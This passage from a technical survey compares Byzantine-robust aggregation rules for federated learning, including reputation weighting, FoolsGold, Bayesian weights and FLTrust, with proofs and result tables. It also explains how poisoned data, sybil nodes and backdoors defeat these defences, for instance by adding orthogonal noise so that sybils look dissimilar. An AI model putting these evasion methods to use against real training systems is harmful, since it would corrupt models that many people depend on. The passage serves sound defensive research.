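When the nodes in the example are grouped in pairs, about half of the pairs contain one node of each kind and average 0, so the median is almost always 0. In general, bucketing into groups of $s$ divides the expected squared distance between good updates by $s$. But one bad node spoils its whole group, so larger groups let the same number of bad nodes spoil a larger share of the averages. The median still works if ten bad nodes among 100 spoil 10 of 50 pairs, but it can fail if they spoil 10 of 20 groups of five.

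Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, giving each node only one or a few kinds of digit. In the runs without an attack, each digit was about half as common as the one before, so a model that recognised only the two most common digits would score about 75%. In the other runs, all digits were equally common and 5 of 25 nodes carried out a mimic attack, in which every bad node copies the updates of one good node. No filter can flag the copies without also flagging the original. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

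| Rule | No attack | No attack, pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The mimic runs were shorter, and the plain mean reached only 93.2% in them even when every node had similar data. Bucketing brought the geometric median close to that level but left Krum far below it. The plain mean did best or nearly best throughout because copying a good node's update is a mild attack, but it would fail against an update like node 5's (-10, -10).

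With bucketing and momentum, the squared gradient settles at a level proportional to $\delta\zeta^2$, the same order as the lower bound, so better rules can improve only the constant. Bucketing also does not resolve the original dilemma. In the ten-node example, averaging the nodes in pairs gives four groups at 0 and one at 5. The median is still 0, so the tenth node's update has no effect on the model even if that node was honest.

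These results apply to nodes that send one gradient per round. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) analyses nodes that take several local steps, as in federated averaging. In its bound, the error due to heterogeneous data grows in proportion to the number of local steps, because nodes with different data drift further apart the longer they train alone.

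### A breakdown point below one half

The limit $\zeta^2$ must hold for every possible model, and Allouah and colleagues show that even simple tasks violate it. Suppose two honest nodes fit a line through the origin with slope $w$, and each has one data point, (1, 0) for the first node and (0, 1) for the second. The first node's gradient is $w$. The second node's gradient is always zero because changing the slope doesn't change the line's height at $x = 0$. The spread of the two gradients is $w^2/4$, which grows without limit as $w$ moves away from zero.

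Allouah and colleagues therefore let the spread grow with the mean gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\lVert g_k(w)-\bar g(w)\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\bar g(w)\rVert^2$$

$G$ covers the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the mean gradient is zero, and $B$ covers how fast disagreement grows away from it. The two nodes above satisfy the condition with $G=0$ and $B=1$. Under this condition, no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

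$$\frac{f}{K}<\frac{1}{2+B^2},\qquad\text{and then}\quad\text{excess error}\ge\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{K-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

The breakdown point is one half only if $B=0$. It falls to a third for $B^2=1$ and a tenth for $B^2=8$. With 10 bad nodes among 100, the fraction in front of $G^2$ rises from 0.125 at $B^2=0$ to 0.167 at $B^2=2$ and 1 at $B^2=7$.

Some honest nodes may have a loss that barely depends on the model $w$. Suppose three of ten nodes pull $w$ towards 0, three pull it equally hard towards some distant value $z$, and the other four have almost no pull. Suppose also that up to three nodes are bad. The right answer is 0 if the bad nodes are the three at $z$, and close to $z$ if they are the three at 0. The other four nodes are honest in both cases but provide almost no evidence about which case holds. Since the attacker can put $z$ as far away as it likes, 30% bad nodes are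 enough to make the error unbounded. If the four nodes have no pull at all, $B^2$ is 4/3 and the formula gives a breakdown point of exactly 0.3.

Allouah and colleagues also trained a digit classifier on ten honest nodes, each holding examples of one digit, and added between one and nine attackers that reversed the signs of their gradients. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, each with the mixing step from *Fixing by Mixing*, all failed once more than a quarter of the nodes were attackers.

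The proof for existing rules requires $\kappa B^2<1$, so their guarantees stop well before the theoretical limit. With 10 bad nodes among 100, the trimmed mean has a proven $\kappa$ of 0.84, which covers values of $B^2$ up to about 1.2, while the impossibility result starts at $B^2=8$.

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, calculated $B^2$ for linear regression instead of assuming a value. If every node draws new examples in each round, $B^2$ shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, so large enough batches satisfy the condition for any fixed $\kappa$, but the error due to real differences between honest nodes remains. Their analysis also assumes that all honest nodes' inputs vary in the same way, so it doesn't cover the mixture of determined and indifferent nodes in the example above. Nor does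 it cover a hospital that trains on the same records every round, because that hospital doesn't draw new examples.

### Poisoned data can be as harmful as arbitrary updates

The attacker in the ten-node example can fill the tenth node with data that favours 10 and then train exactly as instructed, so the node sends an update that an honest node could also send. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, poisoned data can steer the shared model to any target that made-up gradients can reach.

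The proof concerns personalised federated learning, in which each node keeps its own model and a penalty holds it near the shared model. If an attacker's made-up gradients converge and bring the shared model to the target, then some fixed local model would produce the same final gradient. The attacker can therefore label many examples with that local model and train on them honestly. Training recovers the local model, and the shared model ends up as close to the target as the attacker wants.

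The first step requires a convex error function (bowl-shaped, possibly with flat parts), a constant step size and an attack that converges. The second requires that a node with enough consistent data always learns the model those data favour, whatever the other nodes send. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet this second requirement. Deep networks generally don't, because many sets of parameters compute the same function. The theory does apply when only a network's last layer is retrained, but the attacker must then construct inputs that produce chosen values in the layer before it.

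In linear regression, an attacker needs only one poisoned example. Its input must grow in proportion to the number of nodes and its label with the square of that number, so a simple outlier test on the data would catch it. The attacker can avoid this by using many examples of ordinary size. In a digit-recognition test, 2,000 crafted images were enough to attack ten honest nodes with 6,000 images each effectively. The penalty in that test grew with the square of the distance between models. When the penalty grew only in proportion to the distance, which caps each node's influence much as the geometric median does, the made-up gradients behind the attack no longer worked.

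A server that checks whether nodes trained correctly would not catch this attacker, who could hand over the whole dataset and prove that every step was correct. In content moderation, there may be no correct label to compare with, and the attacker can call the data an honest opinion. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that rejecting such data as outliers could mean ignoring the views of minorities.

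Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that the lower bound of order $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$ already holds when bad nodes can only poison their data. The trimmed mean with momentum achieves an error of that order even when bad nodes can send anything, so protecting against the stronger attack worsens the worst case by at most a constant factor. They also found that if every node has a few corrupted examples, the error depends on the noise within nodes and not on $\zeta$. So when hospitals differ a lot, corrupting all the records at ten of 100 hospitals can do more harm than corrupting a tenth of the records at every hospital.

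These results cover the fit to the honest nodes' data, not the greater harm that arbitrary updates can do on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) measures how much changing one honest training example can alter the finished model, since a model that is very sensitive to single examples may generalise badly. Under data poisoning, bad nodes increase this sensitivity by an amount proportional to $f/(K-f)$. Under arbitrary updates, the increase is at least proportional to $\sqrt{f/(K-2f)}$, which grows without limit as $f$ approaches half of $K$. The paper proves the second result only for one robust rule and for federations in which at least a third of the nodes are bad.

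### When the plain mean is enough

Poisoned labels are often less dangerous than poisoned data in general. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng and colleagues assume that a poisoned node's gradient lies within a distance $A$ of the good nodes' mean gradient. This holds for a simple classifier because each example adds its input, multiplied by the error in a predicted probability, to the gradient. That error is always between -1 and 1, whatever the label is.

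Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between a good node's gradient and the good nodes' mean. The plain mean's squared error is of order $\delta^2A^2$, and no method that treats all nodes alike can do better than order $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$. If each node holds only one class of data, $A$ and $\xi$ are about the same size, so no such method beats the plain mean by more than a constant factor. The table gives the bounds in units of $\xi^2$, without constants.

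| Rule | Bound | 10% poisoned | 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $\delta^2$ | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 4 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound contains $\delta$ instead of $\delta^2$. The two results are consistent because $\zeta^2$ is an average over the good nodes, while $\xi$ depends on the most unusual good node. In the ten-node example with an honest tenth node, $\delta\zeta^2$ is 1 and $\delta^2\xi^2$ is 0.81.

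The entries for the robust rules are only upper bounds, so they don't prove that those rules perform worse, but the experiments provide some evidence that they do. Peng and colleagues trained digit and photo classifiers on ten nodes, one of which had poisoned labels. When each node held a single class, the plain mean was the most accurate rule. But the poisoned node then held every example of one of the ten classes, so no rule could have learned that class correctly. When all nodes had similar data, the plain mean was clearly the worst rule for the simplest classifier and about as good as most others for the neural networks.

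The plain mean's guarantee depends entirely on the limit $A$. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' attack on linear regression, a label can be any number, so there is no such limit. Even if nodes agree to "poison only labels", the server can't tell from that agreement what a node will send, although clipping imposes a limit on every node.

### Information that breaks the tie

A larger model can sometimes remove the disagreement. If a model can fit every honest node's data at once, all honest gradients vanish at the best model and $G$ is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training then reaches the optimum despite bad nodes, provided $\delta B^2$ is small enough. They also measured lower $B^2$ in larger networks. But a larger model can't remove the disagreement when two people label the same sentence differently, because no model can fit both labels.

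Knowing how the data differ can also help. If nodes differ only in how many examples of each class they hold, each node can reweight its examples so that the classes count in fixed proportions. According to *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), the differences between honest gradients then vanish as the number of examples grows. Reweighting does not remove differences within a class, such as the difference between slanted and upright handwriting.

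A trusted sample of data on the server could settle the ten-node case. If a tenth of the sample favours 10, the tenth node's report is plausible and 1 is a reasonable answer. But the sample has to include the rare data. If one example in 1,000 is rare, a random sample of 100 misses it 90% of the time, and an honest node that holds such data then looks as suspicious as before.

Group structure helps if the server learns it from a reliable source. Suppose ten of 100 hospitals report the value 10, and the server knows that all ten treat children and that at most four of them are bad. At least six honest hospitals then support the unusual value. Groups that the server infers from the updates don't provide this evidence, because ten colluding nodes would also form a group. The server can still train a separate model for each group, which Data and Diggavi describe as turning one heterogeneous problem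 into several homogeneous ones. It then no longer has to choose between 0 and 1, but a node in a group of its own gains nothing from the federation.

Tracking updates over time exposes a node that behaves well for 50 rounds and then reverses its updates. It can't distinguish an attacker that sends $w-10$ in every round from an honest node with rare data, because their records would be identical. A reputation score based on agreement with other nodes would fall equally for both.

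## Simulations: comparing nodes with each other and weighting them by their record

Simulations can test whether a reputation score helps when attackers and honest nodes send different updates. Researchers split a public dataset among simulated nodes, make some of them send bad updates, and measure how many of those nodes the server detects and how accurate the model becomes.

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019) proposed Adaptive Federated Averaging in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*. In each round, the server removes suspicious nodes from the average. Across rounds, it gives less weight to nodes it has often removed and eventually blocks them.

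### Choosing which tail to cut

In each round, the server does the following:

1. It averages the models of all nodes it has not yet removed in this round. Node $k$ has the weight $p_k n_k$, where $p_k$ is its reputation score and $n_k$ its number of examples.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity $s_k$ between each node's model and that average.
3. It calculates the mean, the median and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these similarities.
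4. If the mean is below the median, it removes every node with $s_k<\text{median}-\xi\sigma$. Otherwise it removes every node with $s_k>\text{median}+\xi\sigma$.
5. If it removed any node, it raises $\xi$ by 0.5 and goes back to step 1. If not, the latest average becomes the new shared model.

The threshold $\xi$ starts at 2. The second rule in step 4 removes the nodes most similar to the average, which makes sense when a large bad update has pulled the average towards itself. In the five-node example, the updates of nodes 1 to 4 have cosines of about -1 with the plain mean, and node 5's cosine is 1. The mean of the five similarities is -0.59 and the median is -1.00, so the server looks for bad nodes at the upper end. With $\sigma=0.80$ the cut-off is 0.60, and node 5 goes. On the second pass the other four all have similarities above 0.98 and stay. (The paper's running text prints the second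 inequality the other way round, which here would remove the four good nodes. The pseudocode has it right.)

If all good nodes have one similarity and all bad nodes another, $\sigma$ is at most half the gap between them, so the starting cut-off of $2\sigma$ catches any minority of bad nodes. The second pass uses $2.5\sigma$, which catches bad nodes only if they make up less than 20% of the remaining nodes. Raising the threshold protects good nodes from repeated cuts but can let a second group of attackers through.

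The calculation above used updates, whereas the published algorithm compares full parameter vectors, which can change the outcome. If the shared model stands at (100, 100), all five cosines exceed 0.99999 and node 5 has the same similarity as node 1. Node 2, which is good, deviates most in direction, so the server removes it and then stops removing nodes. The average of the other four moves the model by (-1.75, -1.73), which is worse than the plain mean. The example is extreme because node 5's update lies along the line from zero to the shared model. In the tests with random updates, Muñoz-González and colleagues used noise large enough to outweigh the shared model's parameters.

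### The score and the block

The score $p_k$ estimates how likely node $k$ is to send a good update. The server describes its uncertainty about that probability with a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. Every node starts with Beta(3, 3), which is centred on 0.5. Each round in which the node passes the filter adds 1 to the first parameter, and each round in which it fails adds 1 to the second. After $g_k$ passes and $b_k$ failures, the score is the mean of the distribution:

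$$p_k=\frac{3+g_k}{6+g_k+b_k}$$

The server permanently blocks a node once the probability that its quality lies below 0.5 exceeds 0.95. Six failures and no passes give Beta(3, 9), with a score of 3/12 = 0.25. The probability that the quality lies below 0.5 is then about 0.967 (the same as the chance of at least three heads in eleven coin tosses), which exceeds the limit. After five failures, the probability is 0.945, just below the limit. Muñoz-González and colleagues give five rounds as the minimum, which would match this result if they counted rounds from zero.

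The score gives old rounds as much weight as recent ones. A node that turns malicious after passing 50 times has a score of 0.95 at that point, and the server blocks it only after 69 failures. The filter may still remove its bad updates individually, but any that pass get nearly full weight. A node can also offset a poor score by overstating its example count. A node with a score of 0.25 that reports three times its true count gets the same weight as an honest node with a score of 0.75.

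### Results of Adaptive Federated Averaging

The experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), Spambase (emails) and CIFAR-10. The researchers divided each dataset equally among 10 or 100 nodes and made 30% of the nodes bad. Each bad node added random numbers with a standard deviation of 20 to the model, labelled all its examples as class zero, or trained on inputs with heavy noise. The table gives the test error in per cent for ten nodes, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

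| Rule | MNIST, none bad | MNIST, random updates | MNIST, flipped labels | CIFAR-10, none bad | CIFAR-10, flipped labels | CIFAR-10, noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Federated Averaging | 2.80 | 2.99 | 2.96 | 31.94 | 33.14 | 31.61 |
| Plain mean | 2.56 | 90.03 | 8.48 | 30.11 | 72.75 | 30.01 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.82 | 3.17 | 11.55 | 32.61 | 43.99 | 32.62 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.96 | 4.01 | 78.98 | 53.34 | 58.33 | 52.95 |

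Multi-Krum's error of 78.98% is not typical. It varied by about 23 points between splits, and with 100 nodes the error on the same task was 4.62%, compared with 3.98% for Adaptive Federated Averaging and 90.20% for the plain mean. Over all 32 combinations of dataset, attack and federation size, Adaptive Federated Averaging was significantly better than Multi-Krum in 25 and worse in one, and better than the median in 20 and worse in two.

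On the three easier datasets, the server blocked every bad node. On CIFAR-10 it blocked all the nodes that sent random updates and at least 90% of those with flipped labels, but only 20% of the noisy nodes in the smaller federation and 2.7% in the larger one. Accuracy held up despite the noisy nodes, but the plain mean also did just as well with them as without them, so the noisy-node test provides no evidence that blocking protects the model. The table of blocking rates covers only bad nodes, so it doesn't give a false positive rate.

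The equal, random split of the data also made the task easier. All honest nodes had similar data, so none looked unusual, and their scores would have risen more or less together. Weighting by $p_k$ hardly changes the average when honest nodes have similar scores, so the filter and the block probably account for most of the gain. The experiments did not include backdoors, and Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that subtler attacks might succeed.

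The method is fast because it compares each node with one average instead of with every other node. With 100 nodes on MNIST, the server took 0.35 seconds per round, compared with 3.68 for the median, 4.51 for Multi-Krum and 0.03 for the plain mean.

### FoolsGold: distrusting nodes that are too alike

Adaptive Federated Averaging requires a majority of good nodes, but an attacker who can register fake nodes, known as sybils, can easily outnumber them. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, demonstrated the problem with ten honest nodes that each held images of one digit. They added sybils that held images of 1s labelled as 7s. With one sybil, the model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, the figure rose to 96.2%, because the sybils outnumbered the only honest node that held correctly labelled 1s.

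Their defence, FoolsGold, reverses the usual suspicion. It assumes that sybils working towards one goal send more similar updates than honest nodes with different data do. The server proceeds as follows:

1. It adds up all of each node's updates so far, which averages out some of the randomness of single rounds.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between the totals of every pair of nodes and notes each node's highest value, $v_i$.
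3. It "pardons" nodes that resemble a more suspicious node. Wherever $v_j>v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$.
4. It gives each node the weight $\alpha_i=1-\max_j c_{ij}$ and divides all the weights by the largest one.
5. It replaces each weight by $\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5$ and sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

The last step makes the weights almost binary. A weight below 0.38 becomes 0, a weight above 0.62 becomes 1, and only those in between stay graded. Without this step, 990 sybils with a weight of 0.01 each would together have about as much influence as ten honest nodes.

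Suppose A and B are honest and C and D are sybils. C and D have a similarity of 0.95, A has a similarity of 0.5 with each of them, and all other similarities are 0.1. Pardoning multiplies A's similarity to the sybils by 0.5/0.95, which reduces it to 0.26. A and B then each get a weight of 1, and C and D each get 0. Without pardoning, A's weight would be 0.72.

In tests on digits, faces, network traffic and product reviews, FoolsGold stopped most attacks by groups of sybils. On the digits, it withstood 990 sybils against ten honest nodes. This is consistent with the proof that no rule can tolerate a bad majority, because in that proof bad nodes can send anything, while FoolsGold relies on their updates being alike.

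That assumption also leads to low weights for honest nodes with similar data. If C and D were two honest hospitals with similar patients, they would still get a weight of 0. In the five-node example, the updates of nodes 1 to 4 have pairwise cosine similarities above 0.95. Before pardoning, node 5 would get the highest weight because its update resembles none of the others.

The 2020 conference version, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, reports such mistakes on the network-traffic data. In one test, FoolsGold penalised an honest node as if it were colluding with a lone attacker. In another, the researchers switched pardoning off. The attack still failed, but the error on the targeted class rose, a sign that the server was penalising honest nodes.

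Similar data among honest nodes did not always cause problems. Fung and colleagues varied how much the honest nodes' data overlapped, from one class per node to uniform samples of all classes. Attacks by five sybils never succeeded on more than about 1% of the targeted images. Random batches still made honest updates differ a little, and dividing by the largest weight magnifies small differences. But the test measured only the attack's success, not the effect on honest nodes.

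FoolsGold looks for nodes whose updates resemble each other, so it can't detect a lone attacker. Fung and colleagues recommend adding a second defence. In their test with one strong attacker and five sybils, FoolsGold and Multi-Krum together stopped both attacks, while neither stopped both alone. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022), a study of backdoors in networks that classify graphs, found that a lone attacker under FoolsGold could even make the model fail at its ordinary task, probably because FoolsGold gave the attacker's unusual update a high weight and the honest nodes' similar updates low ones.

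Sybils can also make their updates look different. Suppose two of them want to send the same update $a$. One sends $a+z$ and the other $a-z$, where $z$ is at right angles to $a$. The sum is still $2a$, but the cosine between the two updates is

$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert z\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

which is 0 if $z$ is as long as $a$. This attack succeeded on the digits when FoolsGold compared all parameters. It failed when the server compared only the 10% that mattered most to the model's output, since the attackers had hidden the noise in parameters that hardly affected predictions. Comparing only 1% made honest nodes look alike and lowered accuracy.

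In another attack, the sybils calculate their own similarity and send poisoned updates only while it is low. With enough sybils this defeats FoolsGold, though the attacker has to guess the right similarity threshold. If the sybils can send poisoned updates in only a quarter of the rounds, the attacker needs about four of them for every honest node that opposes them.

Most of the published results used only the current round's updates, not the update history. Fung and colleagues tested the history separately with sybils that trained on one example at a time, which made their updates erratic. The server caught them only when it used the history. To keep a history, the server must recognise returning nodes, which it generally can't do with phones. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) adds that memory and the number of pairwise comparisons limit FoolsGold to modest federations.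 The comparisons took less than 1.5 seconds with 50 nodes.

### Weights without a record

Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, dispense with the record and estimate afresh in each round how likely each node is to be honest. They start from an ideal rule: of all groups of $K-f$ nodes, average the one whose models lie closest together. This rule has a proven robustness coefficient $\kappa$ of

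$$4\left(1+\frac{f}{K-2f}\right)$$

or 12 with 40 bad nodes among 100, compared with 17.3 for Multi-Krum. However, the server would have to know $f$ and check every possible group, and there are 125,970 of them for 20 nodes with eight bad ones.

The practical method replaces the choice of a group with a probability $\pi_k$ for each node. The server alternates between two calculations. It takes the mean of the models weighted by $\pi_k$, along with their spread around it, and then updates the probabilities:

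$$\pi_k^{\text{new}}=\left(1+\frac{K-\sum_j\pi_j}{\sum_j\pi_j}\cdot\frac{1}{\ell_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the height of a bell curve at node $k$'s distance from the mean. A distant node has a small $\ell_k$ and therefore a small $\pi_k$. The fraction in the middle is the current estimate of bad nodes per good node, so the server doesn't need to know $f$ in advance. The published pseudocode starts every $\pi_k$ at 1, but the formula then always returns 1, so an implementation has to start slightly lower. The proof for the ideal rule doesn't cover this approximation.

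The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 20 nodes, eight of them malicious, and moderately uneven data. One attack reversed and enlarged the updates, and the other planted a backdoor.

| Rule | Accuracy under reversed updates | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10% | 100% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 78% | 96% |
| Multi-Krum | 88% | 8% |
| Bayesian aggregation | 88% | 8% |

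The Bayesian method matched Multi-Krum without being told how many updates to keep, a number the researchers had to give Multi-Krum. It also withstood up to nine attackers that behaved honestly in some rounds. Because it judges only the current round, an attacker does not benefit from first building up a good reputation. But the server also cannot use a consistently bad record as evidence, so it has to detect each attack from a single round of updates.

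Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, treat the weights as something to train along with the model. Their method, FedLAW, looks for the model $w$ and the node weights $a_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_k a_k F_k(w),\qquad \sum_k a_k=1,\quad 0\le a_k\le t,\quad \text{at most } s \text{ weights above } 0$$

where $F_k$ is the error on node $k$'s data. Without the cap $t$, all the weight could go to the one node whose data are easiest to fit. With 200 nodes, $s=120$ and $t=1/120$, the only possible solution is to exclude 80 nodes and weight the rest equally. A higher cap allows unequal weights, so this formula includes hard exclusion as a special case.

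Each step takes two exchanges with the nodes. The server first collects gradients and uses the current node weights to build a trial model. The nodes then report their errors and gradients for that model. A node's weight rises if its first gradient agrees with the group's gradient at the trial model, and falls if its reported error is high. The server keeps the $s$ highest weights and adjusts them to satisfy the other conditions.

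In simulations with 200 nodes, 40% of which had flipped labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best of the other defences, Bulyan, which combines Krum with coordinate-wise trimming, reached 62.2%. With more uneven data and reversed gradients, FedLAW led 59.4% to 56.2%. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds.

Parsa and colleagues argue that unequal weights can make up for classes that become scarce when the server removes nodes. But the formula doesn't directly correct for scarce classes. It favours nodes with low errors, and an honest node with rare data is likely to have a high error. An attacker can also report a false error, which they analyse in a separate theorem. The server still has to choose $s$, which amounts to guessing how many nodes to exclude.

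### Restoring wrongly excluded nodes

A server can check the excluded nodes a second time in case it excluded some by mistake. *FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) uses this approach to defend against backdoors. The server first divides the nodes into a trusted and an untrusted group according to how well each node's model connects to its neighbours. For each parameter, it then reverses the sign of any value far outside the middle half of the values. Finally, it compares the untrusted updates with the average of the trusted ones, readmits those with the highest cosine similarity to that average, provided it is positive, and weights them by that similarity.

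The researchers added these stages one at a time, using 50 nodes, a fifth of them malicious, and heterogeneous data. Each cell gives the backdoor's success rate followed by the accuracy on ordinary images.

| Stages in use | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping only | 96.3% / 87.0% | 85.6% / 88.6% | 50.0% / 73.3% |
| Grouping and sign reversal | 1.8% / 86.7% | 1.8% / 89.3% | 8.2% / 74.4% |
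| All three stages | 3.5% / 87.7% | 0.5% / 90.4% | 4.7% / 76.2% |

Readmission raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average. The backdoor rate rose slightly on one dataset and fell on the other two, so readmission did not obviously weaken security.

Only nodes that disagree moderately with the majority benefit. In the earlier example of ten nodes, nine favour the value 0 and the tenth favours 10. While the model lies between those values, the tenth node's gradient points the opposite way from the others, so its cosine is -1 and the server never readmits it. Reversing unusual values can hurt such a node even more than excluding it, because the model then moves away from the value that fits the node's data. But the reversal was important against backdoors. On CIFAR-10, setting the unusual values to zero or to the median instead left the backdoor's success rate above 40%.

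Ding and colleagues also retested FoolsGold. On CIFAR-10, with the more uneven of two data splits, the backdoor succeeded 83.6% of the time under FoolsGold, compared with 85.4% under the plain mean. They suggest that the malicious updates were not similar enough for FoolsGold to detect.

### Exclusion or a smaller weight

In the ten-node example, the best compromise between excluding the tenth node (which gives 0) and keeping it at full weight (which gives 1) is the probability $q$ that the node is honest. The expected squared error is $q$ for exclusion, $1-q$ for full weight and $q(1-q)$ for the compromise:

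| Probability that the node is honest | Exclude | Keep at full weight | Best graded weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 |

Grading halves the error when the server has no information about a node and makes almost no difference when the evidence is nearly conclusive. But none of these methods provides a realistic value of $q$ for nodes with rare data. The score in Adaptive Federated Averaging, for instance, measures how often a node has passed the filter, which an honest but unusual node may rarely do.

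The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't make up for a smaller weight by sending a larger update. Adaptive Federated Averaging therefore needs its filter in every round, whatever the nodes' scores. The Bayesian weights are less vulnerable to larger updates because, like those of the geometric median, they shrink as an update moves away from the others.

Hard cut-offs remove some good nodes even when nobody attacks. In *Dynamic Defense Against Byzantine Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues (2020) combine a cut-off with weighting. Their server ranks the nodes by accuracy on a validation set, aims to give the best ones double weight, and excludes any node whose gap to the best exceeds about three times the average gap. The rule assumes that the gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which case 4.8% of nodes fall beyond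 the cut-off by chance. Giving those nodes a graded weight instead would do little harm if they were honest, but it would also let in some of the bad nodes that the cut-off is meant to exclude.

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRAG, a method that changes an update's direction instead of its weight. DRAG mixes each update with a reference direction, a running average of past updates, scaled to the update's own length. This turns the update towards the reference, and turns it further the more the two disagree. At a medium setting, with a reference direction of (1, 1), node 5's (-10, -10) would become (10, 10), which points the right way but is about ten times too long. In the basic version the nodes make this correction themselves, so a malicious node can skip it. The attack-resistant version takes the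 reference direction from trusted data on the server.

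## Simulations: comparing each node with a reference the server trusts

A server can obtain a trusted direction by training on its own data. In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and trains on it in every round as a node would. Employees can write or label the examples, as Google's staff did by typing on the Gboard keyboard. A provider that has already trained the model on clean data can keep some of that data, as the server in *Federated Art Chase* (2026) does with 1,000 images.

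### FLTrust

In each round, the server does the following:

1. It trains the shared model on the root data, which gives its own update $\Delta_0$.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity $c_k$ between each node's update and $\Delta_0$.
3. It sets negative similarities to zero. The result is the node's trust score.
4. It rescales every node's update to the length of $\Delta_0$.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by the trust scores.

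As a formula, the combined update is

$$\frac{\sum_k \max(0,c_k)\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k}{\sum_k \max(0,c_k)}$$

Suppose the server's own update in the five-node example is (1, 1):

| Node | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.000 | 1.000 | (1.00, 1.00) |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.981 | 0.981 | (1.18, 0.78) |
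| 3 | (0.9, 1.1) | 0.995 | 0.995 | (0.90, 1.09) |
| 4 | (1.1, 1.0) | 0.999 | 0.999 | (1.05, 0.95) |
| 5 | (-10, -10) | -1.000 | 0 | (-1.00, -1.00) |

The result is (1.03, 0.96), close to the good nodes' mean of (1.05, 0.975). If node 5 had sent (10, 10), its score would have been 1, but step 4 would have shrunk its update to (1, 1). The formula doesn't use example counts, so a node gains nothing by overstating them.

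Without step 3, node 5 would have a score of -1, so its update would be reversed and added to the others, while the sum of the scores would fall from 3.97 to 2.97. The result would be (1.71, 1.62), about two thirds too long. When Cao and colleagues left this step out on handwritten digits, the error rose from 5% to 28% even without an attack.

The FLTrust paper reports tests on six datasets with 20% malicious nodes and only 100 root examples. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for 100 nodes. Half the images of each class went to one group of ten nodes and the rest to the other groups. The trim attack pushes the trimmed mean and the median as far as possible against the direction of training. The adaptive attack does the same to FLTrust, and the attacker knows every update, including the server's.

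| Rule | Error, no attack | Error, flipped labels | Error, trim attack | Error, adaptive attack | Success of an enlarged backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 16 | 21 | 81 | 90 | 100 |
| Krum | 54 | 56 | 51 | 58 | 7 |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 27 | 72 | 69 | 96 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 25 | 45 | 75 | 82 | 96 |
| FLTrust | 18 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 2 |

On all six datasets, FLTrust's error under untargeted attacks was at most four points higher than the plain mean's error without an attack. Krum and the trimmed mean did much worse, even though both used the exact number of malicious nodes as an input.

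### Why a malicious majority need not win

In the earlier case where two nodes send (1, 1) and two others send (-10, -10), the server can't identify the good pair from the nodes' updates alone. If the server's own update is (1, 1), it can identify the good pair by comparison, even if 98 nodes send (-10, -10) instead of two.

In FLTrust, every update with a positive score lies within 90 degrees of the reference and has the same length, so the average can't point away from the reference or be longer than it. Suppose ten good nodes agree exactly with the reference and 90 malicious nodes all send the same update at an angle $\theta$ to it. The part of the result that lies along the reference, as a fraction of the reference's length, is

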